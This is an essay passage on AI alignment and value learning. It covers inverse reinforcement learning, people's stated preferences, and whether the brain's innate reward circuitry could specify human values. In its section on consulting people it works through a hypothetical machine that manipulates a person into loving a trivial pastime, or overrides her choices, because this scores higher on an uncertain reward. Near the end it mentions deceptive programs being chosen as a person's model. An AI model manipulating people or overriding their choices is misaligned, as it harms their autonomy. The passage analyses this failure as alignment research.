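A reader of a forum version of the proof said that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought this was reason enough to reject the idea that he wanted the opposite of what he apparently wanted. Armstrong answered that excluding one particular reward takes at most one bit, but that many wrong rewards are simpler than the right one, and excluding them all would amount to writing out the right one by hand. The reader thought that each such test would eliminate large numbers of wrong rewards at once. Both points are consistent with the counting argument.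 If the wrong pairs together outweigh the reasonable one by a factor of 2^d, the assumptions have to supply about d bits, and a test that rules out half of the weight supplies one bit.

A short assumption can still pick out a long reward if it specifies where to find the reward. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a procedure that scans an agent's code for a part that scores histories and a part that uses those scores to choose actions, then returns the scoring part as the reward. The procedure has the same length whether the reward takes a hundred bits or a billion to describe. No such procedure works on every possible program, and a person has no source code to scan, though data from inside the brain might serve instead.

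Most researchers instead assume a particular planner. The most common choice is noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(value of the action). This takes one line to write, but it treats systematic mistakes as preferences. If Maria walks into a trap 80% of the time and avoids it 20% of the time, the model implies that she values walking into it ln 4, or about 1.4 units, more than avoiding it. More observations make this estimate more precise but don't correct it.

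*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a richer planner, whose agents can hold false beliefs and who discount the future hyperbolically. A hyperbolic discounter may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. The method infers preferences, beliefs and biases together from movements through a simple grid world. When a few actions fit several explanations, as they often do, the model reproduces the range of explanations that people give. This is good evidence that assumptions of modest size can work, but only for small problems where the designers already know which mistakes to look for.

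Even with the correct planner, behaviour does not fully determine the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that a noisily rational agent behaves the same if we add to its reward a bonus for being in each situation and subtract the discounted bonus expected in the next one. Over a whole game, all the bonuses cancel except the one for the starting position, which no move affects. This ambiguity is milder than Armstrong and Mindermann's because experiments can reduce it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews proofs that watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward up to a constant, and that watching experts with different planning horizons also reveals how much they discount the future. These proofs assume the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices.

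According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that noisy rationality tolerates many kinds of error in the assumed planner, whereas perfect rationality tolerates none. No standard model tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of the effects of actions. For example, a model that wrongly assumes a man knew a restaurant was closed will infer that he wanted to go to a closed restaurant. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters generally doesn't contain enough information about the reward to work out the best policy.

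So a few simple assumptions can break the tie, but a good fit to behaviour is weak evidence that they are the right ones, because any planner that can produce π fits it perfectly when paired with some reward. Recent work still needs such assumptions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), for instance, assumes that players are approximately optimal, and aims for a reward that preserves their strategic behaviour rather than the exact reward.

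### What people say they want

After the game, Maria says, "I wanted to win, but I didn't see the bishop," which gives evidence that none of her moves could. Her wish to win contradicts the indifferent and negated accounts, and her explanation that she missed the bishop contradicts the fitted account because it attributes the blunder to her planner.

LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that language is necessary for robust alignment. He compares a machine and its users to a mechanic and a car owner, whose problems arise largely because one knows things the other doesn't. Closing complicated gaps in knowledge requires a rich channel of communication, and he thinks only language is rich enough, because it can combine a limited vocabulary into an unlimited number of messages. He doesn't claim that language is sufficient.

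Maria's remark is also behaviour. π includes everything she would say, so the indifferent account predicts the remark as confidently as the reasonable one does. Her words are a different kind of evidence from the rest of her behaviour only if the learner assumes that people usually mean what they say about their wants. That assumption rules out many wrong accounts, and stating it in English takes only about 50 bits, at 1 bit per character, for a learner that already understands English. "People usually say the opposite of what they want" takes about as many, so a preference for simplicity doesn't favour either one, but a designer can choose the first.

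The assumption is only approximately true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of survey questions changes what people report about their own values. People also have values they never put into words, as King Midas did, and they may say things to win approval. A learner that takes every statement literally would copy these errors into V. It can correct some of them by comparing statements with choices, but then needs a rule for which to believe when they conflict. Someone who says she wants to stop smoking and lights a cigarette may want to stop but fail to act on it, or she may be saying what her doctor hopes to hear.

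A pretrained language model may already contain much of what people assume in such cases, because its training data includes many descriptions of people failing at things they wanted. That could make K(V|D) small even though K(V|π) is large. Results on unstated preferences are less encouraging. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) presents a benchmark of 290 household preferences, such as whether to wash or cut an apple when someone asks for it to be prepared. Models failed mostly at inferring the preference from past behaviour, and much less at planning once they had it. They recovered much of the lost performance when they stated the preference before acting. These preferences involve few human errors, so the benchmark does not test the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but it suggests that models struggle with even this easier inference.

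### Copying or consulting people

A learner that only needs to do as well as a person can avoid the division. Cohen and colleagues' imitator needs only a model of π, and Abbeel and Ng's learner can match an expert's results without finding the expert's reward. But a machine that copies Maria will also lose the queen. Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, wrote in an introductory note to the forum version of the proof that a machine would have to understand people's systematic biases to do better than they do.

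Copying Maria at her best might be enough for many purposes. A machine could predict the move she would choose after an hour's thought, or after talking to a stronger player, and play it. The designer must specify which conditions improve her judgement, and that is a normative assumption about her planner. But "more time and better information" is much shorter than a list of every bias, and most people would accept it for chess. It is less clear which conditions would improve someone's judgement about whether to leave a marriage.

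A machine that consults Maria can change what she wants, although consulting her seems safer still because she can reject a suggestion she dislikes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that their formalism covers this case, because π includes how she would act after flattery, propaganda or drugs. Her behaviour afterwards could be explained by the machine having overridden her wants, or by her true reward having always included wanting whatever she wants in that state.

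Even a small probability for the second account can change what the machine does. Suppose the machine gives it 1%, and leaving Maria alone is worth 50 points on either account. Manipulating her into loving some trivial pastime would be worth 45 points by her original wants and 1,000 by the new ones. The expected total is 0.99 × 45 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 54.6, so the machine manipulates her. If no outcome could be worth more than 100 points, the total would be about 45.6 and the machine would leave her alone.

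A cap doesn't entirely remove the incentive. Armstrong and Mindermann note that if a person is less than fully rational, a machine that knows her reward exactly can still score higher by overriding her choices. It could turn Maria into a flawless player with or without her consent. She would probably object, because she wants to win by her own moves, but the machine can't determine from π alone whether that wish is part of her reward or another of her mistakes.

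## Does the brain's value machinery offer a shorter description?

Many different accounts of what Maria wants fit her behaviour, but her brain produces that behaviour in only one way. If one part of her brain supplies the signals that make experiences good or bad for her, and another part learns how to respond to them, we might be able to derive V from a description of the first part. That description could also be short, because the genes that build that part can hold only a limited amount of information.

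### A learning system and a steering system

In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum and acquires its contents during life. The steering system, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs instincts and reactions that are mostly innate. Byrnes thinks the learning system starts with some structure, like a new image-recognition network whose designer has fixed which layers connect to which but left the connection strengths random. Genes lay out the large-scale wiring of the cortex, so each region tends to learn certain kinds of pattern, but it still has to learn them.

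The steering system works more like a list of rules. One might be that when the body is close to starving, the sex drive falls, pain tolerance rises and eating becomes more rewarding. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a review article that has not yet been peer reviewed, compare such rules to the code in commercial tax software. No general principle generates either set of rules, so each rule has to be written individually. In the brain, evolution did this over many generations. In their account, the steering system is the brain's reward function. It determines what counts as success, and the learning system works out how to succeed.

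Byrnes has twice guessed how long this list is. In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, a LessWrong post, he put the innate reward circuitry at perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). In his *Book review* of a work on the hypothalamus, he guessed, with low confidence, a few thousand lines for that region. A program of 5,000 lines with 40 characters each takes up 200,000 bytes, or 1.6 million bits, which is 1/500 of the LessWrong post's low estimate for V. At 1 bit per character it would be only 200,000 bits, which 560,000 comparisons could carry if people's answers depended only on that program.

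Pseudocode understates the program's length, though. The phrase "close to starving" stands for circuits that monitor blood sugar, fat reserves and the contents of the stomach. Chen and Macosko explain that even swallowing, which looks simple, requires a circuit in the brainstem to activate dozens of head muscles in the right order while adjusting to the person's breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway. They say the steering system stores hundreds of such patterns. If 300 of them took 100 lines each, the program would have 30,000 lines, or about 10 million bits. However, most of the added lines would control movements like swallowing, which have little to do with values.

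### What the genome can specify

The size of the genome is the main evidence that the innate part is short, because it limits how much wiring genes can dictate. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculated the size of a full list of the brain's connections. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits, so the whole list takes 3.7 × 10^15 bits, around 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. A worm with 302 neurons and 7,000 connections could have its whole wiring diagram in its DNA, but a human brain has to grow from rules. Zador's simplest example is a rule that connects every neuron to its four nearest neighbours.

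Zador thinks that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt walks within hours of birth, and young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Byrnes emphasises learning instead. Both views are compatible with a small genome, provided that a short set of rules can build a circuit with specific skills.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether this is possible in artificial networks. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a much smaller network to reproduce its connections. The small network, which represents the genome, receives labels for two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Shuvaev and colleagues used it to set the connections in a new copy of the large network, trained that copy further, and repeated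 the cycle.

| Task | Reduction in the number of parameters | Score before any further training | Score of the fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network that played a video game kept nearly all of its skill after it was compressed about 3,500-fold. Compression also seemed to remove some bad solutions. Uncompressed networks that controlled a simulated cheetah often earned their reward by making it tumble or slide along on its back, while the compressed ones made it run normally.

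These results make it more plausible that a small genome can install complicated abilities. They don't show that it could install values, because each network did one narrow task. A compressed digit recogniser learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a random network did. The small network also received information directly from the trained one, whereas genes can't copy what an animal has learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this and expect natural selection to have a similar overall effect.

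### Evidence from cell types

If the steering system consists of many separate rules, it should contain many kinds of cell, and recent brain surveys have found many. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* describes a 2023 study by Kimberly Siletti and colleagues, who sampled more than three million cell nuclei from three donors' brains. They sorted the cells by gene activity into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, with high diversity in the midbrain and hindbrain. The brainstem and hypothalamus have many more types of neuron than the cortex, which Siletti said had surprised the team a little (Axios, *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types*, 2023). A later survey, *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, divided about 433,000 cells into 452 clusters at its finest level.

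Chen and Macosko explain the pattern by the division of labour. The cortex grows by copying the same units, much as engineers enlarge an artificial network by adding more of the same layers, so it needs few new cell types and little extra design information. The steering system grows by adding new cell types for new problems. Experiments on rodents link particular groups of its cells to thirst, itch, nausea and social isolation. In people, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has produced despair, shame and extreme generosity. These findings suggest that the reward program covers more than bodily needs, and Chen and Macosko include compassion and curiosity in it.

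The explanation has two weaknesses. Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring their distinction, so their agreement with him isn't independent support, although the cell counts are. They also describe the cell types in these regions as highly distinct, but *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, a survey of the mouse brain, reports that clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain differ less from one another than clusters elsewhere do. Some of the apparent variety may therefore be small variations on common designs, which would make the reward program shorter.

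The counts allow a rough check on Byrnes's guess of 1.6 million bits. Suppose a description of the circuit lists, for each of the 3,313 subclusters, 20 others that it acts on. Each name takes about 12 bits, so the list takes roughly 780,000 bits. With 100 others, it takes 3.9 million. Byrnes's guess falls between these figures, but nobody knows the right number of partners, and the list leaves out what makes each type of cell respond. It is also doubtful that the genome should be treated as a program, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) argues that it is neither a blueprint nor an algorithm. Pseudocode would describe what the finished circuits do, so there is no reason to expect the same lines in the DNA.

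### The reward program is one term in a sum

The main objection to this route is that a short reward program can produce values with a long description, because what people come to want also depends on what happens to them. Byrnes, who makes this point himself, likes a brand of chocolate, the Charles River, a neighbour called Dani and perhaps 5,000 other things, and there are obviously not 5,000 genes for them. Genes for taste contribute to the chocolate, and genes that affect his sense of beauty may contribute to the river, but he would like the river a bit more if he had had his first kiss there. He estimates that everything an adult likes or desires would take millions or billions of lines, or about 3 × 10^8 to 3 × 10^11 bits at 320 bits a line.

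Chen and Macosko's comparison with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, helps show when the objection applies. AlphaZero's reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and everything it learned about pawns and king safety came from pursuing that reward. Here the short reward does limit the length of what the program learned, because the rules of chess are also short and AlphaZero played only against itself. Anyone who reran its training with the same code and the same stream of pseudo-random numbers would get the same player. Maria, by contrast, learned partly from the town where she grew up, which nobody can regenerate from a page of rules.

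For a person, the sum has five terms:

K(V) ≤ reward program + learning algorithm + life experience + address + readout, up to small corrections.

The address identifies one brain in the world. A learner with a record of the world can use the address to look up what happened to that person, which reduces the experience term. The readout is the program that extracts V from the resulting mind.

| Term | Rough length in bits | What a pretrained language model already has |
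|---|---|---|
| Reward program | 2 × 10^5 to 10^7 | Many descriptions of hunger, loneliness and pride, but no account of the circuits |
| Learning algorithm | Unknown, but probably below the 6.6 × 10^8 of conserved DNA | An algorithm of its own, which differs from the brain's |
| Life experience | 1.4 × 10^9 to 1.5 × 10^10, from what people retain or process | Much of what many lives have in common, and little about most individuals |
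| Address | 33, to pick one of 8 billion people | Nearly all of it, for a person whose name it knows |
| Readout | Unknown | No method that anyone has shown to work |

The experience term is the largest of those with an estimate, and it may be too low. It counts what a person remembers or consciously processes, but simulating the learning would require the raw input, which comes to about 10^14 constraints over a lifetime at Hinton's rate of 10^5 per second. Experience also affects things that look innate. Replies to a post on the subject cite a study of an illusion in which two equal lines appear to differ in length. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari saw no illusion.

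A learner doesn't need all of that input from its designers. In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, one participant recalls the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby's argument that genes can leave out anything a child is sure to encounter, such as gravity or the behaviour of solid objects. A machine that has learned physics already has this part of the experience term. A language model has also been trained on text about weddings, bullying and grief, but it lacks information about the particular events that shaped one person's values, such as those that made a woman devoted to her sister and wary of priests.

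A good reply to the objection is that people partly choose their experiences. Byrnes uses this to explain why genes account for more of the variation in behaviour as people grow older. He imagines a girl, Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian arguments appealing. She may never hear such arguments in a sheltered childhood, but as an adult she meets many people and reads many books, and the arguments that appeal to her stay with her. If this is common, someone who knew the reward program and the general character of a society could predict much of what a person will end up valuing. This would shorten the experience term but not remove it, because they could predict that Alice will find some authoritarian cause but not which one.

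### How can genes refer to something a person has yet to learn?

The estimate of a few thousand lines also assumes that the rules can work with simple inputs. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that they have to. For example, a child who fears death must first learn the concept of death, which is stored in neurons that differ from one child to the next. A gene can't specify a circuit that responds when those neurons are active, because nothing indicates which neurons they will be when the brain forms. According to Turner, the same applies to thinking about one's family, noticing a sunk cost or judging that someone has higher status. However, genes can attach rewards to sensory signals, because the nerves from the eye arrive at predictable places, so an innate detector for cute faces would be possible.

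Turner considered whether concepts might always form in the same relative position, so that genes could rely on the location. People born blind are evidence against this, because their brains develop a very different layout. A circuit tied to the usual location for the concept of a person would miss it in their brains, and they would lack whatever concern for others depended on that circuit. Since people born blind do care about others, Turner infers that no such circuit explains why people care about one another. He gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had produced some other way to detect such thoughts, raised it to 8% after a conversation with another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%.

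An evolutionary psychologist in the heritability discussion objected that the same argument would rule out spines and retinas, which genes build without ever examining a finished one. Genes produce slightly different versions, and selection keeps those that work. Turner's side replied that evolution did produce caring people, but that the argument limits the mechanisms evolution could have used, as chemistry limits how a cell can work. This seems right, but it weakens Turner's conclusion, since a workable mechanism might still be quite specific.

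Two mechanisms came up in the replies to his post. The first relies on the chemical control systems that regulated hunger, danger and mating long before complex brains existed. Evolution could connect the newer learning machinery to signals from these systems instead of to concepts. Turner accepted much of this but didn't see how it would make love for one's family easier to specify. The second mechanism uses a crude innate detector as a stand-in for the concept during a critical period, after which a learned circuit takes over. In imprinting, for example, a newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, usually its mother, and then learns to recognise her in detail. The detector only has to separate the mother from whatever else is around at the time. If a young animal could distinguish 10,000 things, about 13 bits would be enough. The detector can also pick the wrong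 target, since a gosling that hatches in front of a person will follow the person.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised the same puzzle on the Dwarkesh Podcast in late 2025. A desire for food that smells good is easy to explain because smell is chemical, but people also seem to care innately about whether others think well of them, which no sense organ detects. A few weeks later Adam Marblestone, a researcher formerly of Google DeepMind, discussed "Ilya's question" in the episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. According to Web Directions' summary of the episode, his answer is Byrnes's theory that the learning system learns to predict the steering system's reactions.

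Suppose the steering system reacts with alarm to anything small that scuttles. Part of the learning system receives information about whatever the person is perceiving or thinking, and learns to predict that alarm a fraction of a second before it comes. After enough encounters, the best predictor is the learned concept of a spider. The person can then feel alarm when a friend says there is a spider on their collar, even though nothing has scuttled. The genome doesn't have to specify where in the brain the concept will form, because the predictor finds it through its correlation with the alarm.

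This is a plausible way for a short program to attach feelings to abstract ideas, but nobody has shown that it accounts for concern about reputation or justice. It also strengthens the objection about experience, because a predictor attaches the feeling to whatever went with the reaction in one person's life. The same innate signal could become attached to spiders, to a particular cellar or to both. An AI designer has an advantage over the genome because a designer can train a model first and look inside it afterwards, as in the experiments that found directions for good and bad conduct. Byrnes notes another advantage, that programmers write the reward function themselves, while parents have no access to their children's reward centres.

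### Pointing at the person

A person's brain already combines the reward program, the learning algorithm and the experience, so a designer could refer to the whole person without describing any of the three. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked out a version of this idea in *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012). The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "indirect normativity" to mean specifying a procedure that would find the right goal, instead of stating the goal.

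Christiano's procedure starts with detailed records of one person. From these, it defines a mathematical model of that person, choosing the model that a simplicity prior favours given the records. It then places the model in a simple imaginary environment with a computer of unlimited power. There the simulated person can think for as long as they like, look up anything the computer can calculate, and create simulated colleagues to argue with. The machine's goal, U, is defined as the utility function the simulated person would eventually write down.

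The definition is short compared with V. Describing the prior, the environment and the rules for the output might take ten pages, or about 240,000 bits at a byte per character. The records are much longer. If a model of a person takes 10^10 bits, as Bar-Yam guessed, an ideal learner with no other knowledge would need about that much information from the records. At his generous estimate of 1,000 bits per second of behaviour, that means nearly four months of continuous recording. But instruments can collect recordings without anyone judging or understanding the contents, so getting these bits takes people far less effort than making comparisons.

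The saving depends on a definition that, like the one-page chess program, specifies an answer no one could compute. The machine has to reason about U without running the procedure, much as a mathematician can be confident about an unproved statement. A person who had thought for a thousand years would almost certainly not ask for everyone's death. It is much harder to predict whether they would decide that the suffering of fish outweighs the pleasure of eating them, and a machine might act on a bad guess.

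The proposal also handles the readout differently, relying on the person to say what they value instead of on a program that finds values in neurons. The designer doesn't have to separate Maria's wants from her mistakes, because she can correct her own mistakes, but still has to assume that the imaginary conditions improve her judgement. A person who has spent centuries among copies of themselves might come to want things that nobody alive would accept. The model chosen to fit the records might also be one of the deceptive programs that worried Cohen's commenters, and that program would then choose U itself. Christiano thought the proposal was the first precise goal that would not be terrible if a machine pursued it without restriction, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

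### Rewards that people don't endorse

If the steering system's signals were what people value, a good description of them would be useful even without the other terms. Addiction is a test of whether they are. Chen and Macosko explain it as a mismatch between old drives and new surroundings. People have innate drives towards calorie-dense food and social approval, and refined sugar, drugs and social media trigger them more strongly than anything that existed when the drives evolved. They compare this to caribou that still time their migration by day length, although the plants they eat now come up earlier because the climate has warmed.

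An addicted person avoids activities that used to be rewarding and tolerates experiences that used to be unpleasant, such as losing friends, to keep using the drug. A machine that maximised the reward signal would give them a steady supply, and they would be doing well by that measure. Yet many addicted people want to stop, and some take medicine to make the drug less rewarding. Chen and Macosko point to recent clinical success in treating addiction with GLP-1 receptor agonists, which are better known as treatments for diabetes and obesity. Hundreds of cell populations in the steering system carry the receptor, and studies have found that these medicines affect the reward from an addictive drug, the aversion to it and the drive towards relapse. They give people a crude way to edit their own brainstems, which Byrnes remarked adults can't do. Someone who takes one to make an addictive drug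 less rewarding is rejecting part of their own reward function.

A defender of the reward program would have to specify which signals count toward V, because the program doesn't contain that information. The defender could say that the drug has damaged the machinery, and define V as what the signals would be in a healthy brain. This works less well for sugar, where the drive does exactly what it evolved to do. It works even less well for a man who enjoys humiliating a rival and is ashamed of it afterwards, because his pleasure is entirely healthy by biological standards.

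A more promising defence is that the wish to stop also comes from the steering system. A smoker may want to quit because she fears illness, loves her children and feels embarrassed at work, and Chen and Macosko count embarrassment and social bonding among the innate drives. On this view, V is the result of weighing all the drives with full information, and craving is only one of them. That may well be true, but the weighing also uses facts the smoker has learned, such as the effect of smoke on a baby, and habits of reflection she acquired from other people. The reward program would then be one of the inputs to V. Someone who had only the program could list the drives but couldn't say how the smoker would settle the conflict between them.

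### What neuroscience would have to deliver

The first requirement is a functional description of the steering system, which Chen and Macosko acknowledge is still largely unmapped. Current surveys identify cell types by their active genes, so they list the parts but not what each part does. Researchers would have to find out what makes each of thousands of types respond and what effect it has, including types too rare for traditional counting methods to track. Doing this for hunger and thirst isn't enough, because the drives that matter most for V are probably the social ones, which are the hardest to trace to any sensory signal. Byrnes calls it an open question what kind of reward function could predispose someone to authoritarian ideas.

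Researchers would also need to know how the learning system turns steering signals into lasting desires. They could test an account by giving an artificial learner the proposed reward program and a close imitation of a human childhood, then checking whether it came to care about roughly what people care about. The imitation would need to be close because a learner with human drives that grew up in a data centre would attach them to different things. The experiment would also raise the question of whether the learner could suffer. Innate rewards also differ between people and change with puberty and age, so one accurate program would describe one person at one stage of life.

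Even then, the work would not supply the person's life experience, which is the largest term that has been estimated, so a designer would still need a record of it or access to the person who had it. But the results could reduce the feedback a machine needs. For example, a learner that knew people have separate drives for status and affection would have reason to ask about cases where the two conflict. To determine which drives people endorse, researchers would have to combine brain data with what people say after time to reflect and whether they choose to change a drive when a treatment allows it.
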